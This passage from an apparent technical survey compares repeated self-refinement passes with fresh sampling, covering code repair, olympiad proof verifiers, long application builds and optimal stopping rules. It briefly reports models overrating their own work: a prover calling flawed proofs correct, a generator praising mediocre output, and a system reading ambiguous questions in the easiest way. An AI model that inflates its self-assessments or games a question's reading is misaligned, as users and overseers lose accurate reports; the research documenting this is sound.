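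Pan and colleagues measured the gap between the evaluator's score and essay quality against human judgments, but that doesn't show how often a person needs to check the essays. Shukla and colleagues recommend human review between rewrites and no more than three rewrites in a row without it, though they tested neither rule.

A small check can also overstate how often the evaluator agrees with people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the evaluator agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases that its developers had used to tune it, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. Spot checks should therefore use cases that the developers did not use when writing the evaluator's prompt.

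Pan and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour. If marking an essay takes six minutes, having three people mark it costs $7.50, more than twice as much as the most expensive ten-pass loop calculated earlier. It is cheaper to have people mark only the original, the first rewrite and the last rewrite for a sample of essays, with the versions shuffled and unlabelled. If the last rewrite scores no higher than the first, the passes after the first were wasted, even if the evaluator's scores rose.

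## Another pass or a fresh attempt at the same cost

A pass can improve a draft and still be a poor purchase, because the same tokens could pay for fresh answers to the original prompt. A developer therefore has to compare k passes with the number of independent samples that cost the same. If an answer has D output tokens and a critique has F, that number is:

n = 1 + k(1 + F/D)

A draft and three refinement passes use as many output tokens as seven samples when critiques are as long as answers, and as many as five when critiques are a third as long. The formula leaves out input tokens. Each pass takes the draft as input as well as the prompt, while a sample takes only the prompt, so counting input would usually allow a few more samples for the same budget.

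Fresh samples can run in parallel, and they do not share a first draft. An optimizer that revises a draft may repeat its misreading of the question, and the evaluator may not flag it. A fresh sample can make the same mistake, but the earlier draft does not make that more likely.

The drawback of sampling is that something has to choose among the answers. Tests can do this for code, and a majority vote can do it for problems with a single short answer. Voting doesn't work for essays, because each one is different, so the choice has to be made by a person or by a model with the biases described in the last section.

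### Three passes or five answers

Suppose an answer takes 600 tokens, a critique takes 200, and the model's first answer is right 60% of the time. A budget of 3,000 tokens then covers either a first answer and three refinement passes or five fresh answers. The loops in the table below use the repair and breakage rates from the earlier examples of good, weak and perfect checks. For the vote, the table assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers agree.

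| Use of 3,000 output tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three passes, good check | 71.6% |
| Three passes, weak check | 55.1% |
| Three passes, perfect check | 79.5% |
| Five answers, majority vote | 68.3% |
| Five answers, test that recognises a right one | 99.0% |

The loop does slightly better than the vote if its check is good and clearly worse if the check is weak. With a reliable test, generating five answers works much better than the loop, because a fresh answer succeeds 60% of the time and a repair only 20%.

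That lead is exaggerated because it assumes all questions are equally hard. If the model instead gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but most of the questions it fails are hard ones, and a fresh attempt at a failed question succeeds only 37.5% of the time. With five answers and a test, the model now solves 91.6% of the questions. Accuracy with voting falls to 57.7%, below the 60% for a single answer, because the right answer to a hard question is usually in the minority.

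When a test is available, a repair is worth trying if its chance of success per token is higher than that of a fresh attempt at the same failed question. In this example, a repair uses 800 tokens and a fresh answer uses 600, so repairs would have to succeed half the time to match fresh attempts per token.

### Code repair and competition mathematics, 2023 and 2024

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with writing new ones in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder collection of programming puzzles. The model wrote several programs. If none passed the tests, it explained each failure and attempted one or more repairs of each program. It never repaired a repair, so the experiment covers only a single pass. For comparison, the model wrote the same total number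 of programs from scratch.

For GPT-4 on APPS, ten programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, but two programs with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh ones. Repairs therefore did better when spread over varied programs than concentrated on a few. The largest gain from repair was 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS. The pattern was much the same when counting tokens instead of programs. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model worked on one program at a time and stopped at the first success, which fits the earlier recalculation of Arimbur's token counts.

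Repairs and fresh attempts both succeed more often on easier problems, so a problem being easy does not show which to choose. GPT-4's repairs worked 49.6% of the time on the easier HumanEval problems and 10.8% on APPS. Better feedback favours repair. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of 40 failed programs with those of human programmers, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human ones.

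In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its answers by fine-tuning it on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. They then tested it on 500 competition problems. Each revision was a single generation in which the model saw up to four earlier answers but no written critique, so they counted it as one sample. Revising in sequence narrowly beat sampling in parallel.

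The best mix of revisions and fresh attempts depended on the difficulty of the question. With 128 generations per question, the model did best on easy questions when it used all of them in one chain of revisions, and on harder questions when it made several fresh starts and revised each one. A plausible reason is that revision improves an answer that is already close, while a hard problem may need a different approach. Snell and colleagues chose the mix for each level of difficulty and beat 256 parallel samples with as few as 64 generations.

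That fourfold saving leaves out the compute needed to estimate how hard a question is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question, eight times the larger of those two budgets. Their model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision, so they had to select the final answer from the whole chain, by a vote or with a separately trained verifier.

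Olausson and colleagues found that repair helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more on harder problems, which seems to be the opposite effect of difficulty. But their best settings combined many first programs with a few repairs, close to the mix that Snell and colleagues recommend for hard questions.

### Votes at exactly the loop's cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven prompting methods with majority voting that used the same number of tokens. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 school arithmetic problems and 150 competition problems. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques, and used a pool of 16 independent answers per question to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be with the same number of tokens.

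None of the methods reliably beat the vote in 36 comparisons. In the 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, it always scored below the vote. Ten of those 18 differences were statistically significant, and two remained significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine with three passes and a similar loop with forced retries still trailed the vote by 3.6 to 10.1 points.

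Asking a model to choose among its own answers was less harmful with larger models. Mirzaei gave each model eight of its own answers and asked it to pick the best. Taking the most common answer instead scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher with the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher with the largest.

Loops that stop on approval also showed a weakness with the smallest model. Reflexion, which retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong, never retried because the model approved every answer. It scored well for the compute it used only because it ran as a single call.

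### One revision against one fresh answer

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested two ways of getting a second answer from five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The model either saw its first answer and could keep or change it, or started afresh. Each test was repeated ten times.

On 709 multiple-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, revised answers scored from 2.0 points lower to 0.4 points higher than fresh ones, depending on the model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 2.0-point loss was significant. When the models guessed a film review's star rating, revision raised every model's mean squared error, by 8% to 29%. Prompting the models to make changes only where they could name a specific error reduced this harm but did not remove it.

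Revision beat a fresh answer by a statistically significant margin in only one case, although the researchers conclude that it never does. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with revision and 53.0% without.

On the multiple-choice questions, the model improved only when it revised after seeing a stronger model's answer. That gain came in the first pass, and further passes, up to five in total, added almost nothing. GPT-5.2, a newer model, dropped from 84.2% to 83.1% after one revision.

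Another test gives some support to the idea that rewrites carry over earlier mistakes. The researchers told each model when its multiple-choice answer was wrong, which left three options, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but Mistral Large corrected only 17.1% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%. Some of the shortfall below chance may come from a second plausible wrong option rather than from the influence of the first answer.

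### Eight solutions, four rounds each

Bilal and colleagues report much better results for repeated refinement. Their system refines eight solutions for four rounds each and then takes a vote. The table compares its average results on five mathematics benchmarks with those of a vote over eight unrefined solutions. The last column is an estimate from their compute figures, assuming that one solution uses an eighth of the compute of eight.

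| Model | Vote, unrefined | Vote, refined | Compute, refined against unrefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | about 34 times |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | about 6 times |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | about 21 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | about 23 times |

Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that this is not an equal-budget comparison. The gains show that refinement can improve results with extra compute, but a larger vote given the same compute might have done as well or better.

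They also tracked how the majority answer changed from round to round. In later rounds, it continued to change from wrong to right, and changes from right to wrong remained limited. Individual solutions were less stable. For some models and rounds, the correction step made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, but majority voting offset much of the loss. A developer who ran one chain instead of eight would have no vote to offset it.

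Most of the largest gain did not depend on criticism. On 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with a plain vote, 58.0% with the full system, and 55.6% with the system minus its critique step. Rewriting alone may have helped this much because many first solutions were unfinished or lacked an answer in the expected form.

One published example shows that a critique may contribute little. One of eight solutions to a geometry problem had the right answer, 28°, before and after every round. The second critique objected to it on the basis of a right angle that is not in the problem. The revised proof then set the wrong pair of angles equal but still arrived at 28°. Another solution was right after rounds two and three and wrong after round four. Five of the eight ended on 28°, so the vote was correct.

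Two of the settings that Bilal and colleagues tried on a smaller set of competition problems use nearly the same number of calls. Ten solutions with two rounds each take 70 calls, and five solutions with four rounds each take 65. Both settings scored 32.5% with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42.5% with Ministral-8B. At roughly this number of calls, the extra rounds improved scores no more than the extra solutions did.

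### A model that decides how many attempts to buy

*ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) lets a model decide how many answers to generate. A controller reads the problem and the answers collected so far, then either requests another answer from a solver that sees only the problem or stops and writes the final answer from what it has. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both controller and solver, with a limit of eight solver calls.

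Qin and colleagues compared this system with two versions of Self-Refine on the same model. The first version stopped as soon as the critic judged the draft correct. The second prompted the critic to withhold approval until there had been at least two rewrites. Scores are percentages, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Method | HLE-Verified (100) | LiveCodeBench (175) | GPQA-Diamond (198) | BabyVision (388) |
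|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Self-Refine, early stopping | 53.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 21.4 |
| Self-Refine, no early stopping | 58.0 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 21.1 |
| Vote over eight answers | not run | not run | 83.3 | 23.2 |
| Model chooses from eight answers | 58.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 23.2 |
| ATLAS | 56.0 | 82.3 | 85.9 | 23.7 |

HLE-Verified is a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, and BabyVision consists of questions about images. With early stopping, the critic accepted most first drafts on the other three benchmarks, so the loop seldom rewrote them. Forcing rewrites raised accuracy on those three by 1.7 to 5.0 points and made almost no difference on BabyVision.

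More passes may not be the whole reason, because the second critic was also prompted to be more sceptical. It was instructed to set the draft's reasoning aside and form its own view of the question first, which is close to making a fresh attempt as part of the critique.

ATLAS came within two questions of the forced version of Self-Refine on the three text benchmarks and answered ten more questions correctly on BabyVision. It also cost substantially less on average across GPQA-Diamond and BabyVision. It requested between 1.9 and 2.8 answers per question on average, and requested all eight for only one of the 861 questions. Choosing from a fixed set of eight answers cost more than twice as much as ATLAS on every benchmark. On HLE-Verified, for example, it cost $3.71 a question, compared with $1.59 for ATLAS.

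Qin and colleagues also tested a compromise between revision and sampling. The controller could send the next solver a short instruction, such as to try a different method or examine a particular step, without showing it the earlier answers. This version solved 89.1% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 82.3% for the original, which is 12 more problems at about the same cost.

### Why the results disagree

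Differences in compute budget best explain why studies disagree about whether several rounds of refinement help. Bilal and colleagues found the clearest gains, but their refined solutions used many times the compute of the solutions they were compared with. Mirzaei tested models from the same family on similar problems with equal compute and found no advantage, so the models' small size can't explain Bilal and colleagues' gains.

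The tasks also differed in how much a rewrite could fix. A long solution to a competition problem can contain a slip or stop too early, and a rewrite can fix either. The answers in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* were a choice or a rating with a sentence or two of explanation, so there was little reasoning to correct. On the multiple-choice questions, four of those five models also started between 75% and 83%, and DeepSeek-R1 started at 95%, so a second pass could turn many right answers wrong. The model was asked only whether it agreed with an earlier answer, whereas the other experiments had a separate critique.

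Model strength may matter too. Forced rewrites without any outside check helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasons at length before it answers, on three benchmarks. Compared with a vote over eight answers, the forced loop got four more questions right on GPQA-Diamond but eight fewer on BabyVision. Neither comparison gave both methods the same number of tokens, so Mirzaei's finding remains untested on a strong current model.

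### Restarting after failed repairs

A repair loop can also abandon a program that resists repair and write a new one. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a way to time the restart. They measured how much each successive repair contributed for 18 models on HumanEval and fitted an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of repairs and λ the rate of decay. The number of repairs after which effectiveness has fallen by θ percent is:

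t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

Llama 3.1 8B had a λ of 1.11, so its repairs lost half of their effectiveness after 0.6 attempts and 80% after 1.4, which Adnan and Kuhn round up to one and two. The effectiveness of Codestral 22B's repairs decayed more slowly, with a λ of 0.34, and reached the same thresholds after three and five attempts.

At the chosen point, the program erased the conversation and gave the model only the original problem. The model got six attempts in total, including the first draft, with or without a restart. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

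| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
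| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

The later restart helped all nine models. The earlier one helped seven, by slightly more on average, but the other two each solved one fewer problem. Restarts don't have to use more tokens, because they discard a long history. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's token use fell from about 108,000 to 89,000.

The gains from starting over help explain why repairs lose effectiveness. Part of the decline must come from easy problems leaving the loop first, as in the earlier example of mixed difficulty. But if the remaining problems were just too hard for the model, starting over would not help. The failed code and its error messages probably also keep the model on an approach that does not work.

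The evidence for the formula itself is weaker, because Adnan and Kuhn calculated the restart points from HumanEval and tested them on the same benchmark. They also did not compare these points with a simple rule, such as always restarting after two repairs, or with generating six fresh programs. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from restarting, and in Arimbur's tests five fresh samples from that model had also solved more problems than four repairs.

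## Mathematical proofs and long projects: systems that run many passes

In most cases so far, the first two to four passes brought most of the gain. Some systems that write mathematical proofs or whole applications run for much longer. One allows up to 16 rounds of revision on a pool of proofs, and another spends 5 to 15 rounds on the design of a single web page. Their results are strong, but most were measured only at the end of the run, so they don't show how much the late passes contributed.

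Researchers who work on proofs call the evaluator a verifier. It has to check every step, because one invalid step makes a proof wrong even if its conclusion is true.

### Huang and Yang's olympiad pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest with six problems that require full proofs. One model plays every role under different prompts, with no web search, code or other outside check:

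1. The model writes a solution. If it can't find a complete one, the prompt asks for partial results that it can prove.
2. The model reviews and improves its solution.
3. The verifier checks the solution step by step and writes a fault report.
4. An optional call reviews the report and deletes faults that are not real.
5. The model corrects the solution using the report, and the new version returns to step 3.
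6. The program accepts or rejects the solution.

Step 2 adds a second call because one is too short for the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro is limited to 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. In the second call, it can continue unfinished work as well as correct mistakes. *Long-horizon Reasoning Agent for Olympiad-Level Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) likewise describes context limits of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as too small for the hardest olympiad problems.

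The verifier is prompted to find faults and leave the repairs to the solver. For each fault, it must quote the passage and classify it as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logic, as when a proof concludes from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. This fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 1. The verifier then skips the steps that rely on the error but still checks independent parts of the proof. A justification gap is a step that may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier assumes the step holds and checks everything after it. One report can therefore cover the whole proof and identify the lines the solver needs to change.

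The program accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five. It rejects a solution if critical errors or major gaps persist through the iterations, though Huang and Yang don't specify how many iterations that takes. They also run the whole procedure several times independently. Their code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025), starts ten runs by default, and they recommend 10 to 20 for harder problems.

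The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. In a separate evaluation by the benchmark group MathArena, each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its own best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The comparison does not control for compute. An accepted solution takes at least seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), so ten successful runs would take at least 70, not counting corrections. The first Gemini solutions to two of the problems also used hints, such as a suggestion to try induction. Later runs solved both without hints but used more compute.

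MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. The pipeline with Gemini scored 94.5%, and Gemini alone scored 57.7%. This is better evidence that the pipeline works, because outsiders ran it on new problems. However, the result does not show how many passes the gain required.

None of the three models solved the sixth IMO problem, which is about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be on the left in one row and on the right in another.

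Self-refinement lowered accuracy in the 2023 reasoning experiments, but Huang and Yang judged their system's first drafts to be quite poor, so there were few correct proofs that refinement could make wrong.

### Why a long loop needs more than one approval

Each extra pass gives the verifier another chance to approve a flawed draft by mistake. Suppose it misses the flaw in 30% of checks and approves a correct proof in 95%. If the checks are independent, requiring several approvals has these effects:

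| Approvals required | One flawed draft accepted | At least one of ten flawed drafts accepted | Correct proof accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 97% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 2.4% | 77% |
| 64 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 4% |

If a loop requires only one approval and writes ten flawed drafts in a row, it will almost certainly accept one of them. Requiring five approvals nearly removes that risk, but the loop then rejects about a quarter of correct proofs. If it required 64, it would reject about half of the correct proofs, even with a verifier that approves them 99% of the time.

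In practice, repeated checks by the same model are not independent. If the verifier can never detect the flaw in 5% of flawed drafts, repeating the check cannot bring the false approval rate below 5%.

Huang and Yang report that their verifier seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very probably catch one it had missed. They base this on long use and did not measure an error rate. Huang (2026), however, writes in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* that even the best model graders cannot accurately grade the intermediate reasoning in a technically difficult solution.

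### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the verifier and checking its reports

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to verify proofs instead of relying on a prompt. Mathematicians first scored sample proofs for problems drawn from a collection of 17,503. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If its report had the right format, its reward was:

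1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full marks even if the faults it lists do not exist. A loop would then use passes to repair imaginary errors. So Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's reports too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

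The average grade of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades, so part of the rise may come from reports that fit its grading patterns without being better.

The model that wrote the proofs needed training of its own. When it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward combined the two tasks:

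reward = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy and quality of its self-assessment)

If a proof is worthless, the model can earn up to 0.24 for reporting that honestly, but nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. The finished model writes and verifies proofs.

Shao and colleagues tested up to seven sequential refinement passes on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, with 32 separate runs per problem. Each pass was a single call in which the model received its previous proof and self-assessment and wrote new versions of both. A run ended when the model gave itself full marks or reached a cap on attempts, which varied from one (the first draft alone) to eight (the first draft and seven passes).

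The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the cap on passes increased, partly because each response was limited to 128,000 tokens. The model often detected that its proof was incomplete but had no room left to fix it, so some of the later passes were finishing the first attempt.

Choosing the run that the model itself marked highest out of the 32 gave much higher scores than the average run. A random choice would have matched the average, so the marks helped separate good proofs from bad ones.

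DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs by majority vote over 32 checks, and it may miss the same errors as the closely related model that wrote them. Eight attempts can also use eight times the tokens of one, so the rise in scores does not show that seven refinement passes help more than writing seven fresh proofs.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues combined revision with parallel attempts. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, producing a report each time. In each round, the program selects the 64 proofs with the best average scores and eight reports on each, preferring reports that found faults. The model then writes a new proof from each pair of proof and report, for a total of 512 new proofs. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

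If every new proof receives 64 checks, a problem that uses all 16 rounds takes about 537,000 calls, and more than 98% of them are checks. Selection is also stricter than in an ordinary loop, because a rewrite that damages a proof scores badly and is dropped while other versions survive.

Experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs. These results do not separate problems solved in early rounds from any that needed later ones, so they do not show how many the system would have failed to solve if it had stopped after three rounds.

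Fresh attempts can also replace revision. Huang's 2026 physics agent had Gemini 3.1 Pro write four independent solutions to each sub-problem, then merged them. All five runs earned full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, though the model came out after the contest and the problems may have been in its training data.

### Aletheia: research problems and false approvals

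*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system for research mathematics. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier checks it in ordinary language, and a Reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. In the flowchart published by Google DeepMind (2026), a correct solution becomes the output, and one that needs only minor fixes goes to the Reviser.

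The Verifier sees the finished solution without the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that withholding the reasoning, with suitable prompts, helped the model recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing. They suggest that the model may overlook these flaws because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong solution look better supported than it is, or because training rewards bluffing.

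Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems without using tools. It beat Deep Think, Google's system for reasoning along many lines in parallel, even when Deep Think used more compute. It also returned no answer when its attempts failed. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct.

Another comparison favours Aletheia by design, because Feng and colleagues chose 13 problems that Aletheia had already solved. Deep Think solved 8 of them, with about twice the compute per problem, but it might also have solved problems outside this set on which Aletheia failed.

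The 13 came from a much harder test. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. The system returned 212 answers, and mathematicians could clearly mark 200 of them:

| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

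The Verifier was of some use here. Aletheia returned nothing for 488 questions and a flawed answer for 137, so it withheld an answer in about 78% of the cases where it had no correct one. Most of the answers the Verifier approved were still wrong, because Aletheia could solve so few of the questions. A verifier that works well on contest problems can therefore approve mostly wrong answers on harder ones.

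More checks might not have caught the 50 misreadings. Feng and colleagues say that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way makes it easiest to answer. A verifier that accepts the same interpretation will find nothing wrong with the proof.

Newer versions did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians kept private until February 2026. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia once with each of two base models. Both runs answered the same six problems. By majority expert opinion, four of the first run's answers and five of the second's were correct. Choosing the better answer to each problem gives six correct answers, but the researchers relied on their own expertise to choose, and two of seven experts considered one of the six incomplete.

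Another model call had reviewed the answers before the experts saw them and rejected a seventh answer from the second run. It also judged the first run's proof of Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the revised proof still had a fatal flaw. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule requires. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that GPT-5.4 has difficulty disproving this step because counterexamples are scarce online and missing from the model's knowledge. Repeating the check would not supply that knowledge.

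The second run solved Problem 7 correctly, using about ten times Aletheia's previous recorded maximum compute. The Generator needed far more compute to produce a candidate, which then needed more rounds with the Verifier. This is the best sign that extra rounds can matter on a hard problem, but it is a single case, and the compute figure combines drafting and revision.

*QED* (2026) reports a similar success rate for an open-source system with several agents, which produced complete, original solutions to 5 of 18 research projects.

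### A checker that cannot approve a false step

A program can check a proof written in a formal language. This removes most of the risk of false approval, so it comes close to the perfect check described earlier. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, which writes proofs for the checker Coq. If Coq rejects a proof, a Fixer agent receives the error message and the unproved goal, and revises the proof. The loop continues until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts reach a limit.

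Aria proved all 4,257 target lemmas (intermediate results) in four modules of Iris, a framework for proving programs correct. It ran for about 380 hours without human help, an average of 5.4 minutes per lemma. That time covers the first draft, the repairs and a final rewrite for style, so a typical lemma probably needed few repairs.

### Building applications for hours

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) is an engineer's account of similar loops at Anthropic. Rajasekaran separated the generator from the evaluator because Claude tended to praise its own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was still lenient, but it was easier to prompt it to be sceptical than to prompt the generator to criticise its own work.

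In the design experiments, the evaluator opened each web page in a browser, used it, and scored design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Each run had 5 to 15 iterations and took up to four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off. The later designs tended to be better as a whole, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run.

As in the rerun of constrained writing, stating the evaluator's criteria in the first prompt seems to have improved the first design.

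Late iterations sometimes produced a new idea. After each evaluation, the generator could refine the current design or abandon it for another. In one run, it had produced a polished but conventional museum website by the ninth iteration. On the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms. A cap of three iterations would have prevented this change, but starting from scratch several times might have produced something equally unusual.

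For complete applications, a planner first expanded a short request into a specification. The generator then built one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator jointly set requirements for the finished feature. One sprint for a video game maker had 27 criteria, and work that failed any of the main grading criteria went back to the generator.

Reliable Data Engineering's *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (2026) reports that the game maker cost $200 and a single agent cost $9. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls, while the $200 version was playable. The two runs differed in planner, sprints and evaluator, so the extra $191 cannot be attributed to refinement alone.

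The evaluator also needed several rounds of prompt changes before its grading was reasonable. In early runs, it identified real faults but classed them as unimportant and approved the application. In each round, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and changed the prompt.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and moved evaluation to the end of the build. A music production program took about four hours and $124, including more than two hours of continuous building. In the first round of feedback, the evaluator listed missing functions, such as moving clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the audio recording button was still a dummy and that the sound effects still had no graphical display, which it had also reported in the first round. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks that the model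 can't do reliably alone.

### Long runs made of short loops

A project's running time and cost are a poor guide to how many passes each piece went through. Aria spent its 16 days on thousands of separate lemmas, and the game maker's specification had ten sprints. If each sprint needed two corrections, the project would have had 20 passes, though no feature had gone through more than two. A very long project can therefore still cap each piece at three or four passes.

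The exceptions are systems that keep revising the same piece of work. The table separates their evidence about individual passes from their final results.

| Work | Source of criticism | Passes on one piece | Evidence about later passes | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Same model, separate call | Until accepted or rejected | No scores by pass | 5 of 6 IMO problems |
| Shao and colleagues, in sequence | Same model, trained to verify | Up to 7 | Average score rises with the cap | None separate from the curve |
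| Shao and colleagues, pool | Same model, 64 checks per proof | Up to 16 | No scores by round | 5 of 6 IMO problems |
| Feng and colleagues | Separate verifier agent | Up to a preset limit | More rounds on one hard problem | 6 of 10 problems, better of two runs |
| Rajasekaran, web design | Separate agent using the page | About 5 to 15 | Scores rise, then level off | One engineer's judgment |

Only the sequential DeepSeek experiment measures how proof scores change with the number of passes. It supports a cap above three passes when the proof does not fit in one response and the model was trained to find its own faults. The pool's contest scores don't extend that finding to 16 rounds, because they depend just as much on the 64 starting proofs, the hundreds of rewrites per round and the repeated checks.

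## Stopping rules and how to choose a pass cap

A pass cap alone gives every task the same number of passes, even when a draft was already good after the first or needed one more than the cap allows. With a stopping rule, the system decides after each pass whether another is worth running for that task.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) derives such a rule by treating refinement as an optimal stopping problem, which means deciding when to stop trying for a better result when each further try has a cost. Someone selling a house faces this kind of problem, because each month on the market costs money but may bring a higher offer.

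### When one more pass is worth buying

The calculation uses four quantities:

- x is the score of the best draft so far, from 0 to 1.
- c is the cost of one pass, in dollars.
- β is the value of a draft with a full score, so a draft with score x is worth βx.
- N is the pass cap.

If the loop stops after τ passes, it has produced a draft worth βx and spent cτ. The best rule gives the highest average of the difference:

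maximise E[βx_τ − cτ]

To find that rule, start at the cap and work backwards. After pass N the loop has to stop, so its position is worth V_N(x) = βx. At any earlier point there are two choices. Stopping gives βx. Continuing costs c and leads to a new score x′, from which the same choice arises again. The value of the position is the better of the two, which is the Bellman equation for this problem:

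V_k(x) = max{ βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] }

The second term looks hard to calculate because it includes everything that might follow. A pass that doesn't pay for itself could still lead to a later pass that does. Hammar and colleagues prove that this never happens if the loop uses a keep-best rule and two conditions hold. Both conditions held in the curves they fitted to their data:

- **Monotonicity.** A higher score now never leads to a lower expected score after the next pass.
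- **Diminishing returns.** The expected gain from a pass never grows as the score rises.

Diminishing returns mean that if a pass isn't worth buying at a score of 0.8, it isn't worth buying at 0.9 either. There is therefore a threshold above which the loop should stop. With a keep-best rule the score can't fall, so a loop that has reached the threshold stays there, and no later pass will become worthwhile. Only the immediate gain matters. Because that gain depends on the score and not on the number of passes already run, the threshold is the same after every pass. The whole equation reduces to running another pass only while

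β × (expected gain in x) > c

Without the keep-best rule, the shortcut would fail, because a bad rewrite could push the score back below the threshold and make another pass worthwhile.

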